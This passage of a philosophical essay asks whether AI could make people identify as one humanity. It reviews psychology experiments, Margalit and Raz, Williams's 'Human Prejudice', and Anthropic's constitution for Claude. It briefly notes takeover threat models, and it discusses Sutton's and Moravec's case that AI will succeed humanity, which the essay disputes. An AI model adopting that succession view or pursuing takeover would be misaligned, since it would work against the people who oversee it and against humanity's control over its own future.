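Jackson and colleagues combined their results in an internal meta-analysis and found an average effect on prejudice of d = −0.26. This means the typical person reminded of robots was less prejudiced than about 60 per cent of those who were not. The effect did not vary significantly across studies or between political and income groups. But averaging cannot remove a flaw that several of the studies share, such as hints about the expected answer. The researchers also measured prejudice minutes after the reminder, so they could not tell whether the effect lasts until the next day.

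The researchers also report evidence to the contrary. Across 37 nations, those that had automated fastest over 42 years had also seen larger increases in openly expressed prejudice, partly because unemployment had risen. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people may become more united if they see robots as a new kind of social group, but more divided if they see only an economic change. For example, a humanoid machine on a factory floor might unite people, while a supermarket's self-checkout might divide them. People who do not realise that machines have taken their jobs may blame foreigners. This explanation is plausible, but the international comparison covers decades of real automation, whereas the experiments mostly asked people to imagine robots.

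### People who know AI well

In June 2020, Wang and Peng surveyed 806 Chinese adults about their own use of AI. They distinguished "AI exposure", the use of products that need little understanding, from "AI experience", the use of products that take some knowledge or practice, such as drones. Participants completed the Identification With All Humanity questionnaire, once about Chinese people and once about all humans. People with more AI experience identified more with humanity (a correlation of 0.30), while exposure was not reliably linked to identification. A survey of 886 people half a year later again found a link between AI experience and identification with humanity. In another survey, of 981 people, the link was weaker but remained after controlling for education, travel abroad, age, gender, city and the belief that AI will take almost all jobs.

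Wang and Peng's scores are each person's identification with all humans minus his identification with the Chinese, so they do not measure identification with humanity alone. In June 2020 the average score was −12.8, on a questionnaire where each raw score runs from 9 to 45, so people identified far more with China than with humanity. A drone enthusiast could get a higher score by feeling less Chinese, without feeling closer to the rest of the world. In Wang and Peng's unpublished data, national identification moved the scores in the opposite direction. Its average rose from 37.9 in January 2020 to 41.4 in June, after the outbreak of COVID-19, while identification with humanity hardly changed, so the difference between the two grew.

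For this reason they used raw scores in their last study, which compared 90 Chinese with 87 Americans. AI experience correlated with identification with humanity in both countries, much more strongly among Americans (0.71) than among Chinese (0.36). But some people tick high numbers on every question, which inflates correlations between raw scores, and a correlation of 0.71 between two very different questionnaires suggests that this happened. Wang and Peng acknowledge that their surveys cannot show whether AI experience influences identification with humanity or the other way around. A curious, outward-looking person may also be more likely both to learn about AI and to care about people abroad.

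Their explanation also fits awkwardly with Turner's ratio. They found that people with more AI experience thought AI more humanlike and closer to human ability, and that people with these beliefs tended to identify more strongly with humanity. They conclude that such people see AI as an out-group, though they never asked participants whether they saw it that way. Under Turner's ratio, species identity should weaken as AI seems more human. Both ideas could be right at different times. In 2020, before chatbots such as ChatGPT, many people may have found AI too unlike themselves to be worth comparing with. Once the comparison seems natural, further resemblance may reduce the contrast between humans and AI.

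### When the machine seems to have feelings

Several experiments suggest that humanlike machines can lower people's opinion of one another. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, propose that people who attribute a humanlike mind to a machine start to judge humans and machines by a common standard. Since they still think machines have less of a mind than humans, their view of humans moves down towards their view of machines. Kim and McGill tested this in five experiments whose plans they had registered in advance.

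In one of them, 195 people watched a video of the two-legged robot Atlas either dancing to music or running an obstacle course. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. They were then somewhat more willing to support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and making them wear tracking wristbands. Both groups opposed these ideas on average, with mean support of 3.04 on a seven-point scale among those who saw the dance and 2.64 among those who saw the obstacle course.

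Two experiments measured the proposed shift directly by asking people to place AI and humans on a scale from 0 (a pure object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mentally and emotionally mature human). In one, 280 people read either that AI could recognise and respond to emotions or that it had serious emotional limits. Those who read about its emotional abilities placed AI higher and an average stranger lower than the others did, as the table shows. Everyone then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and could enter a draw for a gift card from either Amazon or Costco. In a similar experiment with 331 people and a virtual customer service assistant, participants could give a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff.

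| What Kim and McGill measured | AI described as emotionally capable | AI described as less emotionally capable |
|---|---|---|
| Humanness of AI in general | 40.9 | 26.6 |
| Humanness of an average stranger | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| Share choosing the Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |
| Humanness of the virtual assistant | 38.6 | 28.1 |
| Humanness of a human operator | 83.7 | 88.3 |
| Share giving away their bonus | 37% | 50% |

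When 651 people read about an AI that offered therapy, one that diagnosed illnesses or one that only summarised questionnaires, those who read about the therapy program took the lowest view of other people. Those who read about the diagnostic program took no lower a view than those who read about the questionnaire program, so intelligence alone did not have this effect.

Another experiment comes close to a test of Turner's idea. Kim and McGill showed 451 people the robot either dancing or running the obstacle course, and told half of them that it could also see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Without these powers, the dancing robot again made people think less of others. With them, the result reversed, and people who saw it dance thought more highly of humans than those who saw it run the course. We would expect roughly this from the worked example if the extra powers moved the robot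 from 4 away to 9. But the powers made no reliable difference to people who watched the obstacle course, so strangeness alone did not cause the reversal. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), a summary from Kim's university, advises companies to emphasise how AI differs from humans and to remind customers when they are dealing with a real person.

These findings do not flatly contradict those of Jackson and colleagues. Kim and McGill had no comparison without a machine, so they show only that emotional AI lowers regard for people more than unemotional AI does. They also asked about people in general, not about foreigners or minorities. A person could feel that all human groups are much the same and still think less of them all, as the individuals in Gaertner and Dovidio's experiment came to like their own teammates less. However, Jackson and colleagues found that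 mentioning robots raised people's ratings of human out-groups, so thinking less of everybody cannot explain their results.

Feeling threatened doesn't necessarily bring people together either. In *The influence of perceived robot threat on workplace objectification*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran eight studies with 3,422 people and found that those who felt threatened by robots were more inclined to treat others at work as tools. The effect was stronger when they felt robots threatened what makes humans unique. If a threat to humanity always strengthened loyalty to it, we would expect these people to treat their colleagues better.

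AI may also change what people think being human involves. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 240 Chinese participants. Some read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, the ability to think, plan and act. Others read that robots were still primitive, and a third group read nothing. Participants then rated whether abilities such as planning and communication were more essential for robots (1) or for humans (7). The average was 4.65 for those who read about capable robots, 5.01 for those who read nothing and 5.20 for those who read about primitive robots. In a second experiment, with 350 people, those who read about capable robots also felt more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring. *Unity without uniformity* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that reminders of generative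 AI led people to put more weight on the mental traits that still set humans apart, especially if they already thought of humans as superior to other beings.

Both teams explain this as "social creativity", the social identity theorists' term for when a group changes the standard of comparison to protect its standing. A school that always loses at football may start to take pride in its choir. If people do the same for humanity, they must care somewhat about how it compares with other things. But the ratings in the agency experiments have a simpler explanation. Someone who has just learned that robots can plan has good reason to think planning is less distinctively human, whether or not they feel attached to humanity.

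### AI as a contest between human groups

All these experiments present AI as something separate from every human group. In politics, people usually hear about AI that belongs to somebody, such as a rival country or a company they distrust, and governments often describe its development as a race. Veitch, Claessens and Everett, whose work appears in the EASP programme, studied how such language affects people in the United States, Britain and Australia. In a survey of 913 people, those who felt more threatened by other groups were more likely to favour loosening the rules on AI. In experiments with 762 people, warnings about a rival's AI made participants feel more threatened but did not increase their explicit support for deregulation. In a further study of 595 people, such warnings made participants more willing to accept a decision to scrap regulations.

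An AI race can make nations more salient by making foreigners seem more different. Suppose it raises the perceived difference between people of the two imaginary nations from 4 to 6, while compatriots still differ by 2. Each nation's ratio of outside to inside differences then rises from 2 to 3. The average difference among humans rises to 4, so an AI that still seems 9 away gives the species a ratio of only 2.25, and people should think of their nations first.

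People also sort AI systems into human groups. In four studies with 1,752 people in the United States and Germany, Wingen, Altenmüller and Dorrough found that people trust a language model more when they think it shares their politics. A conservative who sees one chatbot as conservative and another as liberal does not see AI as a single group outside humanity, and he may feel closer to the conservative one than to some of his fellow citizens.

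Working alongside a machine doesn't make people forget their political divisions either. Dores Cruz and colleagues had almost 5,800 people review an algorithm's recommendations about financial support for locals and immigrants. The reviewers often failed to correct the algorithm's biased recommendations and sometimes made them worse. Democrats and Republicans showed different biases. Paying reviewers to be accurate or giving them clearer instructions helped only a little, and mainly among Democrats.

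## Is AI an outsider to humanity, or could it become a member?

Experiments on whether AI unites people treat it as an outsider to humanity. If humanity means everyone now alive, AI is an outsider by definition. But defining a group by its current members leaves out those who will join later. Some people will become Irish over the next twenty years by moving to Ireland and slowly taking on the culture, and Margalit and Raz allow that outsiders can join an encompassing group in this way. Developers train AI models on a huge part of what people have written. If taking on a culture can make a foreigner Irish, perhaps it could also make an AI a member of humanity.

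### The six features applied to AI

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start by learning to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, from court judgments to recipes. Their developers then train them further to behave as helpful assistants. The finished model displays a good deal of human culture. It can draft a wedding speech in Tamil, or explain why a joke about a mother-in-law would offend one family and amuse another. If humanity's culture is the whole collection of human cultures, a model has taken in more of it than any person has, though still unevenly. People who write a lot, especially in English, produced most of the text it learned from, while people such as herders in northern Nigeria produced almost none.

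Margalit and Raz argue that a common culture matters because it gives people who grow up in it careers, pastimes and kinds of marriage to choose from. A model can describe all of these, but it can't marry, and its developers and users choose its work. Its training also has little in common with an upbringing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its AI model, Claude, to have, acknowledges some likeness between making Claude and raising a child, but adds that Anthropic has much more influence than a parent and a commercial incentive. It also notes that Claude can lack lasting memory and can run as many copies at once. A model's knowledge of human life seems closer to that of a classicist, who can read all surviving Latin without becoming a Roman, than to a child's.

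People belong to humanity without having to earn it. A newborn baby belongs, and so does a man who will never speak again because of a brain injury. An AI that had to pass a test first, however easy, would belong on different terms. This need not exclude it, because an immigrant also has to change before he becomes Irish. But the Irish have long experience of strangers settling among them, whereas humanity has never had a member who was not born to human parents.

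Recognition is a bigger obstacle. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, but a government cannot supply the informal acknowledgement that Margalit and Raz describe. Some people do treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, though they usually know that it isn't human. The acknowledgement must also be mutual, and developers train their models to say that they are not human. Anthropic writes that Claude may be "humanlike in many ways, yet Claude is not a human", and encourages it not to assume that human ideas about memory or experience apply to it. Members of an encompassing group explain who they are by their membership, but a model that followed this guidance would not explain itself by membership of humanity.

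Being an AI has the high social profile that being human lacks. Someone who suspects that a caller is a machine wants to find out before anything else, and the answer changes how she interprets what the caller says.

Members of an anonymous group recognise one another by general signs, and fluent conversation used to be a reliable sign that someone was human. In a 2025 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then guess which was the person. When the researchers told the model GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, participants picked it as the person 73 per cent of the time. But passing for a member is different from being one. If a spy with a perfect accent fools a whole village, the villagers will still say, once they find out, that he was never one of them.

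Judged by Margalit and Raz's features, AI is currently an outsider that knows the culture unusually well. The clearest reasons it is excluded are that people don't recognise it as a member and developers train it not to see itself as one, though both could change.

### Refusing someone who knows the culture

As Margalit and Raz remark, people are badly off when a group's culture shapes them but the group refuses to accept them. Until 2000, for example, a child born in Germany to Turkish parents did not become German by birth. Many of these children had German schooling, friends and ambitions, but their neighbours still called them foreigners. Would an AI suffer the same harm if people trained it on the human record and then refused to accept it as a member of humanity?

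Excluding AI would harm it only if its life could go well or badly. Margalit and Raz describe harm to somebody's life, so their remark does not apply to anything without interests, and it cannot show that AI has them. A library contains more German culture than any child, but denying the library citizenship does not harm it. Anthropic calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" and apologises to Claude for any unnecessary harm it may be causing, in case Claude can be harmed.

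Even an AI with interests might not mind being refused membership. The child in Germany is unhappy partly because she has learned to want the life that others deny her. Developers have some control over what a model pursues, and they could try to make one that knew all about weddings but did not want one. This would prevent the disappointment, but if the AI had interests, it might resemble a servant raised to be content with his station.

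The remark can still guide developers who don't know whether their models have interests. They can avoid giving a model a longing to belong that most people would refuse to satisfy. The remark doesn't oblige anybody to admit AI as a member, since Margalit and Raz observe only that refusing membership does harm.

### Taking part or only imitating

In *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality*, an essay in the magazine Noema, the political scientist Dienstag would base admission on relationships rather than biology or skill. He points out that no single ability separates all humans from everything else, since people with profound brain injuries have rights and computers that beat chess champions do not. He concludes that human equality is a political achievement that rests on relationships such as friendship and citizenship, which require the cooperation of others to enter. Those in such a relationship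 must also have similar motives. For example, a machine that throws balls into the air is not playing catch, and Amazon's assistant Alexa does not hope that Dienstag will have a good weekend when it wishes him one.

Dienstag wrote before ChatGPT and thought that AI made choices only in narrow settings such as chess, which is no longer true. But his objection didn't depend on how well machines talk. A conman talks well and has feelings, but he isn't a friend because his motives are false. Dienstag allows that a machine with values of its own might one day qualify. He thinks the test is whether people who know exactly what the machine is could be persuaded to form an open relationship with it, not whether it can fool them.

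This standard is hard to apply to people who cannot reciprocate in a relationship. Dienstag would presumably say that parents bring a baby into the human conversation before it can speak, and that a family keeps the brain-injured man in it. But if people can include someone who may never take part, they could also include a machine whose motives nobody understands. The obvious reason to treat the two cases differently is that the man is human, but that reason relies on the biology Dienstag wanted to do without.

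He also thinks that people can leave the conversation. Genetically modified humans who held themselves apart from or above everyone else would threaten equality as much as machines that tried to enter the conversation unnoticed.

### Whom "we" covers

Writers on existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential, often say that AI threatens "us". Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks whom they mean. Some do not insist on the survival of *Homo sapiens*. Hilary Greaves, whom he quotes, would not be concerned merely because our descendants had evolved into a different species, and Ord's definition of humanity may include some AI. Neither recommends that AI replace people, but they need a definition of "we" that includes such descendants and excludes a dangerous AI.

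Sauchelli thinks the answer depends on what kind of thing a person is. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism. They can extend "we" to related species, but not to a machine without a biological body. On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, which lasts as long as enough of its memories, intentions and other mental states continue. Whether an AI could be one of us then depends on whether a computer could have such a mind. If consciousness requires living tissue, an ordinary AI could not be one of us, but if it requires only the right organisation, as functionalists believe, a superintelligent AI could be. If such an AI outlived a pandemic that killed every human, "we" might not have died out. Sauchelli doubts that today's AI qualifies, because he is not yet convinced that the relevant kind of consciousness is possible outside biology.

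Sauchelli does not argue for either view, but he tests animalism with a story about people who survive an environmental disaster by gradually replacing most of their bodies with artificial parts, keeping only the upper brain or the nervous system. An animalist would have to call this extinction, and Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree. The story is a good reason not to define humanity by biological bodies. But the people in it had human parents and childhoods and belonged to humanity before they changed, whereas an AI would be joining from outside.

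Being the same kind of thing as us is also not enough to belong to the same group. A conscious Martian with memories and plans would be a mind, but few people would call it a member of humanity for that reason. Sauchelli uses "us" to mean the sum of all the individuals, not a social group. This meaning suits the question of who would survive a catastrophe, but it leaves open whether people would recognise the survivors as their own.

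### Heirs

Some AI researchers welcome the idea that AI will take humanity's place. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and in *Robot* (1999) he argued that people should give them every advantage and step aside when people can no longer contribute. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, urged people in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" to prepare for the change and not to fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because humanity as a whole has no government or consensus, researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power in the long run. He added that people can choose whether to see these machines as offspring and be proud of them, or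 as strangers and be horrified.

Sutton's argument, if sound, shows that nobody will be able to prevent a handover, but not that the machines would be humanity's heirs, since conquerors also replace people who are too divided to resist. He is right that people have some choice about how to regard AI, because membership of an encompassing group depends on recognition. But that recognition has to be general, so a few researchers who are proud of their mind children cannot grant it for everyone.

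The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks. Children grow up among the people they succeed, and they usually inherit when their parents die. A son who locked his parents out of their house would not be inheriting it. For Margalit and Raz, moreover, a group's success matters because of what it does for individuals. If human culture survived only in machines, that would do nothing for the living people who had lost their part in it. If the machines had lives that could go well, those lives would matter too, but that is a reason to care about the machines and not a reason to call them human. (Whether people may prefer their own species at all is a separate question.)

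### Partners

Even if AI is an outsider to humanity, it need not be a rival. Anthropic writes that it wants AI systems and humans to be able to "thrive together", and that the relationship between Claude and humanity is still being worked out. It also doesn't treat AIs as a single group. The worst catastrophes it can imagine include both a takeover by AIs whose goals conflict with humanity's and a seizure of power by a group of humans, including its own employees. It tells Claude that it need not see its character as similar to that of other AIs, and that it should not help them, or even copies of itself, to behave unsafely. On this view, the important distinction is between those who would seize power and those who would not, and either group could include both humans and AIs.

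Anthropic has a commercial interest in persuading people that its product is not a rival, and it admits that its training may fail to produce the character it describes. The word "together" also implies two parties. Norway and Sweden have long been good neighbours without becoming one people, and Norwegians can compare themselves with Swedes without hostility. A friendly AI could therefore still give humans something to contrast themselves with, as long as people saw it mainly as an AI.

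### Team-mates and neutral advisers

People often don't treat robots as outsiders. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) put 81 students into teams of two people and two robots, which competed with similar teams at guessing prices. After each round, the computer supposedly picked a player from the winning team to give all eight players a blast of noise, each at a different volume. The experimenter said the noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as for the people. (In reality each student played alone against simulated results, and nobody heard the loudest blasts.) The students gave softer blasts to robots on their own team than to humans on the other, whether the robots were small humanoids that introduced themselves by name or wheeled discs that could only beep. Which team a player was on had a much larger effect on the volume (partial eta squared 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1) than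 whether the player was human (0.18).

The students did not confuse robots with people. They favoured human team-mates over robot ones, and felt more like a group with them, as the table shows. They liked their robot team-mates about as much as their human opponents, and thought the robots much less capable of feelings such as pleasure and pain. (Fraune's text states the reverse about feelings, but her averages are clear.)

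| Average rating by Fraune's students, from 1 to 7 | Human team-mates | Robot team-mates | Human opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling like a group with them | 5.41 | 4.49 | 3.73 |
| Liking | 6.20 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| Capacity for experience | 5.66 | 3.67 | 5.46 |

The game in *Our Robots, Our Team* forced students to rank the players, since no two could receive the same volume, so the results do not show that anybody wanted to hurt a human. They do show that even an arbitrary team can count for more than the species. In the four experiments of *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, people also favoured their own team, feeling more empathy for team-mates and more pleasure at opponents' misfortunes. The bias was as strong towards robots as towards humans, with one exception. When a losing team's slowest player was to blame for the loss, participants enjoyed the misfortune more, but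 only if that player was human. They seem to have accepted robots as team-mates without holding them responsible as they would a person.

People may also treat an AI as a member of a smaller group without counting it as part of humanity. Many families consider their dog one of them and would spend more on its operation than on a stranger's, but they don't think the dog is human.

Americans often prefer AI to political opponents as a source of political information, and sometimes prefer it to their own side. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports that a nationally representative sample of 1,054 adults preferred AI to human sources of information about political conflicts. In an experiment that gave 284 people an incentive to check political claims well, participants preferred AI to supporters of the other party (d = 0.47) and to supporters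 of their own (d = 0.23), although they recognised that all the sources were equally competent. When 277 people classified shapes instead, they preferred AI to opponents by less (d = 0.19) and did not prefer it to their own side.

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, measured how much people would endure to avoid talking to a political opponent. They offered 608 Democrats and Republicans a choice between discussing immigration for three minutes with a member of the other party and spending some time thinking about their own death. The researchers adjusted the time spent thinking about death until the two options seemed equally bad, and participants then had to do whichever they had chosen last. On average, three minutes with a human opponent was as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06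 minutes for an AI playing an opponent. Some of the dislike was therefore of the opponent's views, whoever expressed them, and much of the rest was of talking to a real opponent.

These preferences don't show that people regard AI as one of their own. From the late twelfth century, many Italian cities hired their chief magistrate, the podestà, from another city because a stranger belonged to none of the local factions. Americans may consult and trust AI partly because it, too, is an outsider.

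People are less welcoming when AI takes part in politics. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the United States and Britain reacted worse to political outreach by AI than by humans, especially if they thought AI risky. Americans who felt more warmly towards people with opposing opinions penalised the AI less, so dislike of political opponents did not make AI more attractive in this case. People may be content to ask a machine for information but still object when it tries to win their vote, as they expect fellow citizens to do.

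AI is therefore a less reliable contrast to humanity than it first appears. In Fraune's game, both teams had robots, so the students could learn nothing about what humans have in common by comparing the teams. The same happens when rival companies, parties or armies each have their own AI. The contrast should be sharpest when an AI belongs to no human group and affects everyone, as a system that governed the whole world would.

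The sense that AI is an outsider could also fade with time. People compare themselves with AI as humans only while they see it as different from them, and companies that sell artificial friends have a reason to make this difference easy to forget. A child who grows up talking to the same AI every day may come to see it as family before anyone explains to her what it is.

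## Is loyalty to one's own species a reason or a prejudice?

A ruler that belonged to no human group, such as an AI that governed the whole world, might make people think of themselves as human far more often than they do now. But an identity can come to mind without deserving any weight in a decision. When the Myers family became the first black residents of Levittown, Pennsylvania, in August 1957, hostile crowds gathered outside their house for days. Many of the neighbours probably thought more about being white that week than in the whole year before, but that gave them no reason to object to the Myerses. A sudden event can also remind people of something that mattered all along, as when a man hears that his mother is ill and realises how long it is since he rang her. Anyone who thinks that AI gives people a reason to stand together as humans has to show that being human is more like being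 someone's son, which is a reason for loyalty, than like being white, which is not.

The best-known defence of species loyalty is the philosopher Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006), which he gave as a lecture shortly before his death in 2003.

### Important to us

Williams begins by rejecting the old belief that humans matter to the universe. Some Renaissance writers thought humans were the finest creatures in it. Luther thought they were wretched sinners, but believed their fall was of the greatest concern to God. Williams suspects that even Bertrand Russell, who wrote gloomily about the smallness of human life in a vast cosmos, held a version of this belief, because people can be insignificant to the cosmos only if it has some standard of significance. Williams thinks it has none. Human lives matter from a human point of view, and there is no higher point of view from which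 they could be precious or trivial.

So a person who puts humans first may mean only that humans are more important to us, not that they are more important than other animals in some absolute sense. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) made "speciesism" a familiar word, thinks this preference needs a reason. Williams replies that "it's a human being" already is one. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send as much help as we can without asking how intelligent they are. Singer would base our concern on the qualities that make someone a person, such as self-awareness and rationality, and look for them in each individual. Williams asks why those qualities should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, being human should count too, because we also value that. If they count because a world that contains them is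 simply better, then abilities that most of us happen to have are important in an absolute sense, and Williams has just argued that nothing is.

Singer's answer is that suffering matters whoever suffers, and that persons can suffer in special ways. Utilitarians sometimes explain this by imagining an observer who takes on all the world's suffering equally. Williams thought that anyone who did this, even for a few seconds, would want to destroy the planet. Singer and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu both objected that the observer would take on the world's happiness too. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, arguing that the happiness would be little consolation to somebody who felt every torture as his own. Grau may be right, but Singer doesn't need the observer, because he can hold that a stranger's pain is as bad as his own without being able to feel it.

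### The wise visitors

Williams says the only question at present about our relations with other animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot argue with us or ask us to justify ourselves. This would change if intelligent visitors arrived from another planet. If they came to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should defend ourselves. He is more interested in visitors who are benevolent, fair-minded and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes instability, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

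Williams expects that humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". They would appeal to loyalty to their species, which he compares to the loyalty that Basque separatists appeal to when they resist their people's absorption by a larger one. He thinks we already act on this loyalty when we send help to the burning building. We have not needed to name it, because no other creature that we know of can be loyal to a different species in the same way.

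The collaborators would have to rely on principles they share with the visitors. Williams allows that such principles might recommend a non-aggression pact, with each species living at a distance. But if the two species lived together, the shared principles might not protect human ways of life at all. The visitors might even conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who hesitated at that point could not be sure his reluctance wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

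Singer answered, as Grau quotes him, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could see no alternative to removing humanity, but if there were none, he thought it would be courageous to overcome our tribal instincts and agree. Savulescu answered less directly that self-interest might give people reason to resist even if they morally ought to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified. Singer's position is at least consistent, and Williams's story doesn't force him to give it up. Grau attributes the disagreement to two sensibilities, one of which accepts conclusions the other finds absurd, and he doubts that further argument will settle it.

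### The racist who stops making excuses

Williams denies that species loyalty works like racism. Racists have rarely thought that "he's black" was enough of a reason for treating someone worse. When they had to defend themselves, they made false claims about black people's intelligence or character. People who put humans first usually make no further claim, because for them being human is the reason. Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove that species loyalty isn't a prejudice, and that a critic could take it as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes.

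Savulescu replies that the difference between racism and species loyalty is an accident of history, since a racist could appeal to skin colour alone. Grau answers that Williams was describing how prejudices have worked in practice, and that an accidental fact about us can still be a deep one. But this does not answer Savulescu's point. A racist could give up every false belief about other races and say only that white people matter more to him. His attitude would then have the same structure as species loyalty, and we would not think much better of him. So if species loyalty is acceptable, it must be because of what people are loyal to.

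Williams has a better argument, which is that the victims of racism can answer back. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how whites should treat them is already prejudiced, whereas with animals there is no other question to ask. But the visitors can answer back too, so species loyalty looks most like racism in the case where Williams wants to rely on it. He can still say that humans would be the weaker party. As he observes, many people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and distrust it in dominant ones, though he doesn't try to explain why. Humanity would be a subordinate group in relation to the visitors, like the Basques, but it is a dominant one in relation to the other animals.

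### Chromosomes and funerals

Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, since it amounts to having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed. He thinks we wouldn't much mind discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon, not carbon, and concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau agrees that we wouldn't mind, but argues that "human being" is an everyday idea, much older than genetics, that would include our silicon neighbours. According to Grau, Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also denies that Williams had a merely biological idea in mind.

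The American philosopher Cora Diamond had described this everyday idea in her 1978 essay "Eating Meat and Eating People". She pointed out that we don't eat our dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be fit to eat. No interest of the dead person explains this. For Diamond, it is part of our idea of a human being that they are not something to eat, and we learn the idea through practices such as naming people and holding funerals for them. A theory that starts from intelligence or the capacity to suffer leaves these practices out. Savulescu points to a different practice. Doctors withdraw feeding tubes from patients in a permanent vegetative state, and he infers that we value persons and not human beings as such. But a family that agrees to this will usually still hold a funeral, which suggests that they never stopped seeing the patient as one of us.

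Grau and Diamond have the stronger case in this exchange, but their answer has two problems. Race was also an everyday idea that meant a great deal to the people who used it, and that did not justify it. And if the silicon neighbours count as human because they have lived among us as humans do, then a shared life is what matters, and people might one day say that a machine has shared one with us too.

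Savulescu traces much of the dispute to a disagreement about reasons in general. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach it by sound deliberation from what already motivates him. Savulescu objects that, on this view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to. Grau replies that deliberation in Williams's sense includes imagination and can lead people to care about things they had neglected. He adds that even if some reasons don't depend on anyone's motives, a reason to care about humanity could be among them.

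### More like a family or more like a race?

In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) accepts that a parent has reasons to favour her own child that nobody else has, but argues that sharing a species isn't that kind of relation, since it is neither close nor personal. Nor is it like sharing a culture, which rests on shared values, because people with the most severe cognitive disabilities cannot share our values any more than animals can. He concludes that it most resembles sharing a race, and doubts that it has any moral importance in itself. Setiya's *Humanism* (2019) defends the opposite view, that we have a reason to care about human beings, including those born with severe cognitive disabilities, that doesn't extend to other animals.

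Even if McMahan is wrong about this, a reason that comes from a relationship applies only to those who are in it. If my brother is ill, I have a reason to cancel my holiday that you don't have. McMahan notes that Martians would have no relationship with severely disabled humans, and so no reason of this kind to treat them better than animals. At most they would have to consider the feelings of other people, as we should be kind to a neighbour's dog for the neighbour's sake. Likewise, species loyalty may give Williams's resisters a reason to side with humans, but it cannot show the visitors that they ought to leave.

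Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, conclude that favouring one's own is justified only when the attachment is valuable in some way. Most of us would let a man save his drowning brother before two strangers, as Margalit would let him save his wife before one. But we would not accept shared race as a reason to save one person before another.

An attachment to all humans may be valuable because it protects people without requiring them to qualify. Singer and the philosopher Michael Tooley hold that someone with severe dementia is no longer a person, and that the reasons for not killing her are weaker. If being human is enough for protection, healthy people know that they won't lose their standing when they fall ill. Margalit and Raz find this security in unearned membership, and loyalty to a race cannot offer it to everyone. But this is mainly a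 reason for humans to protect one another, and it gives them much less guidance on how to regard visitors who threaten nobody's life.

### What an awakened identity is worth

Margalit and Raz add in a footnote that belonging to an encompassing group is valuable in itself, even though they defend self-government only as a means. But they judge a group's interests by what those interests do for individuals. If a threat made people feel intensely human, the feeling would therefore count if it gave them a culture or self-respect they would otherwise lack.

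Threats sometimes produce culture. Russia, Prussia and Austria ruled Poland between 1795 and 1918. Mickiewicz wrote the national epic, *Pan Tadeusz*, in exile in Paris, and from the 1880s a secret university taught in private flats in Warsaw. Poles inherited books, songs and schools from those years as well as a grievance. Humans under pressure from AI might also create things together that they would not have made otherwise. But the identity that psychologists have measured a few minutes after people read about robots has not yet given anyone a new way to live, so it adds little to humanity's claim.

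Self-respect is a stronger ground than species loyalty for objecting to rule by outsiders. If powerful visitors treated humans as unfit to govern themselves, their low opinion would apply to everybody, and nobody could take comfort in belonging to a more respected people. Margalit and Raz hold that humiliation harms people even when they are wrong to feel it. So even if Singer is right that species loyalty is a prejudice, the people who have it would suffer under the visitors' rule, and Singer's own theory would count their suffering. A resister can therefore object without appealing to loyalty, by arguing that the visitors' rule would make people miserable, which is a reason fair-minded visitors would understand.

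The visitors might answer that people are mistaken to feel humiliated. Margalit and Raz accept that a group that wrongly feels persecuted might be better served by correcting its mistake, though they warn that this isn't always possible. But people can resent a manager without being mistaken. A hospital patient can know that the nurses respect him and still hate being told when to go to bed.

However, a group's hurt feelings do not always justify giving it what it wants. In the 1960s some white people in Mississippi felt humiliated at having to share a lunch counter with black customers, and their distress was no reason to keep the counters segregated. Margalit and Raz can explain why, since they also count the interests of people outside the group. Human resentment of outside rule should weigh heavily if the visitors would lose little by going home, and less if human independence would harm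 others.

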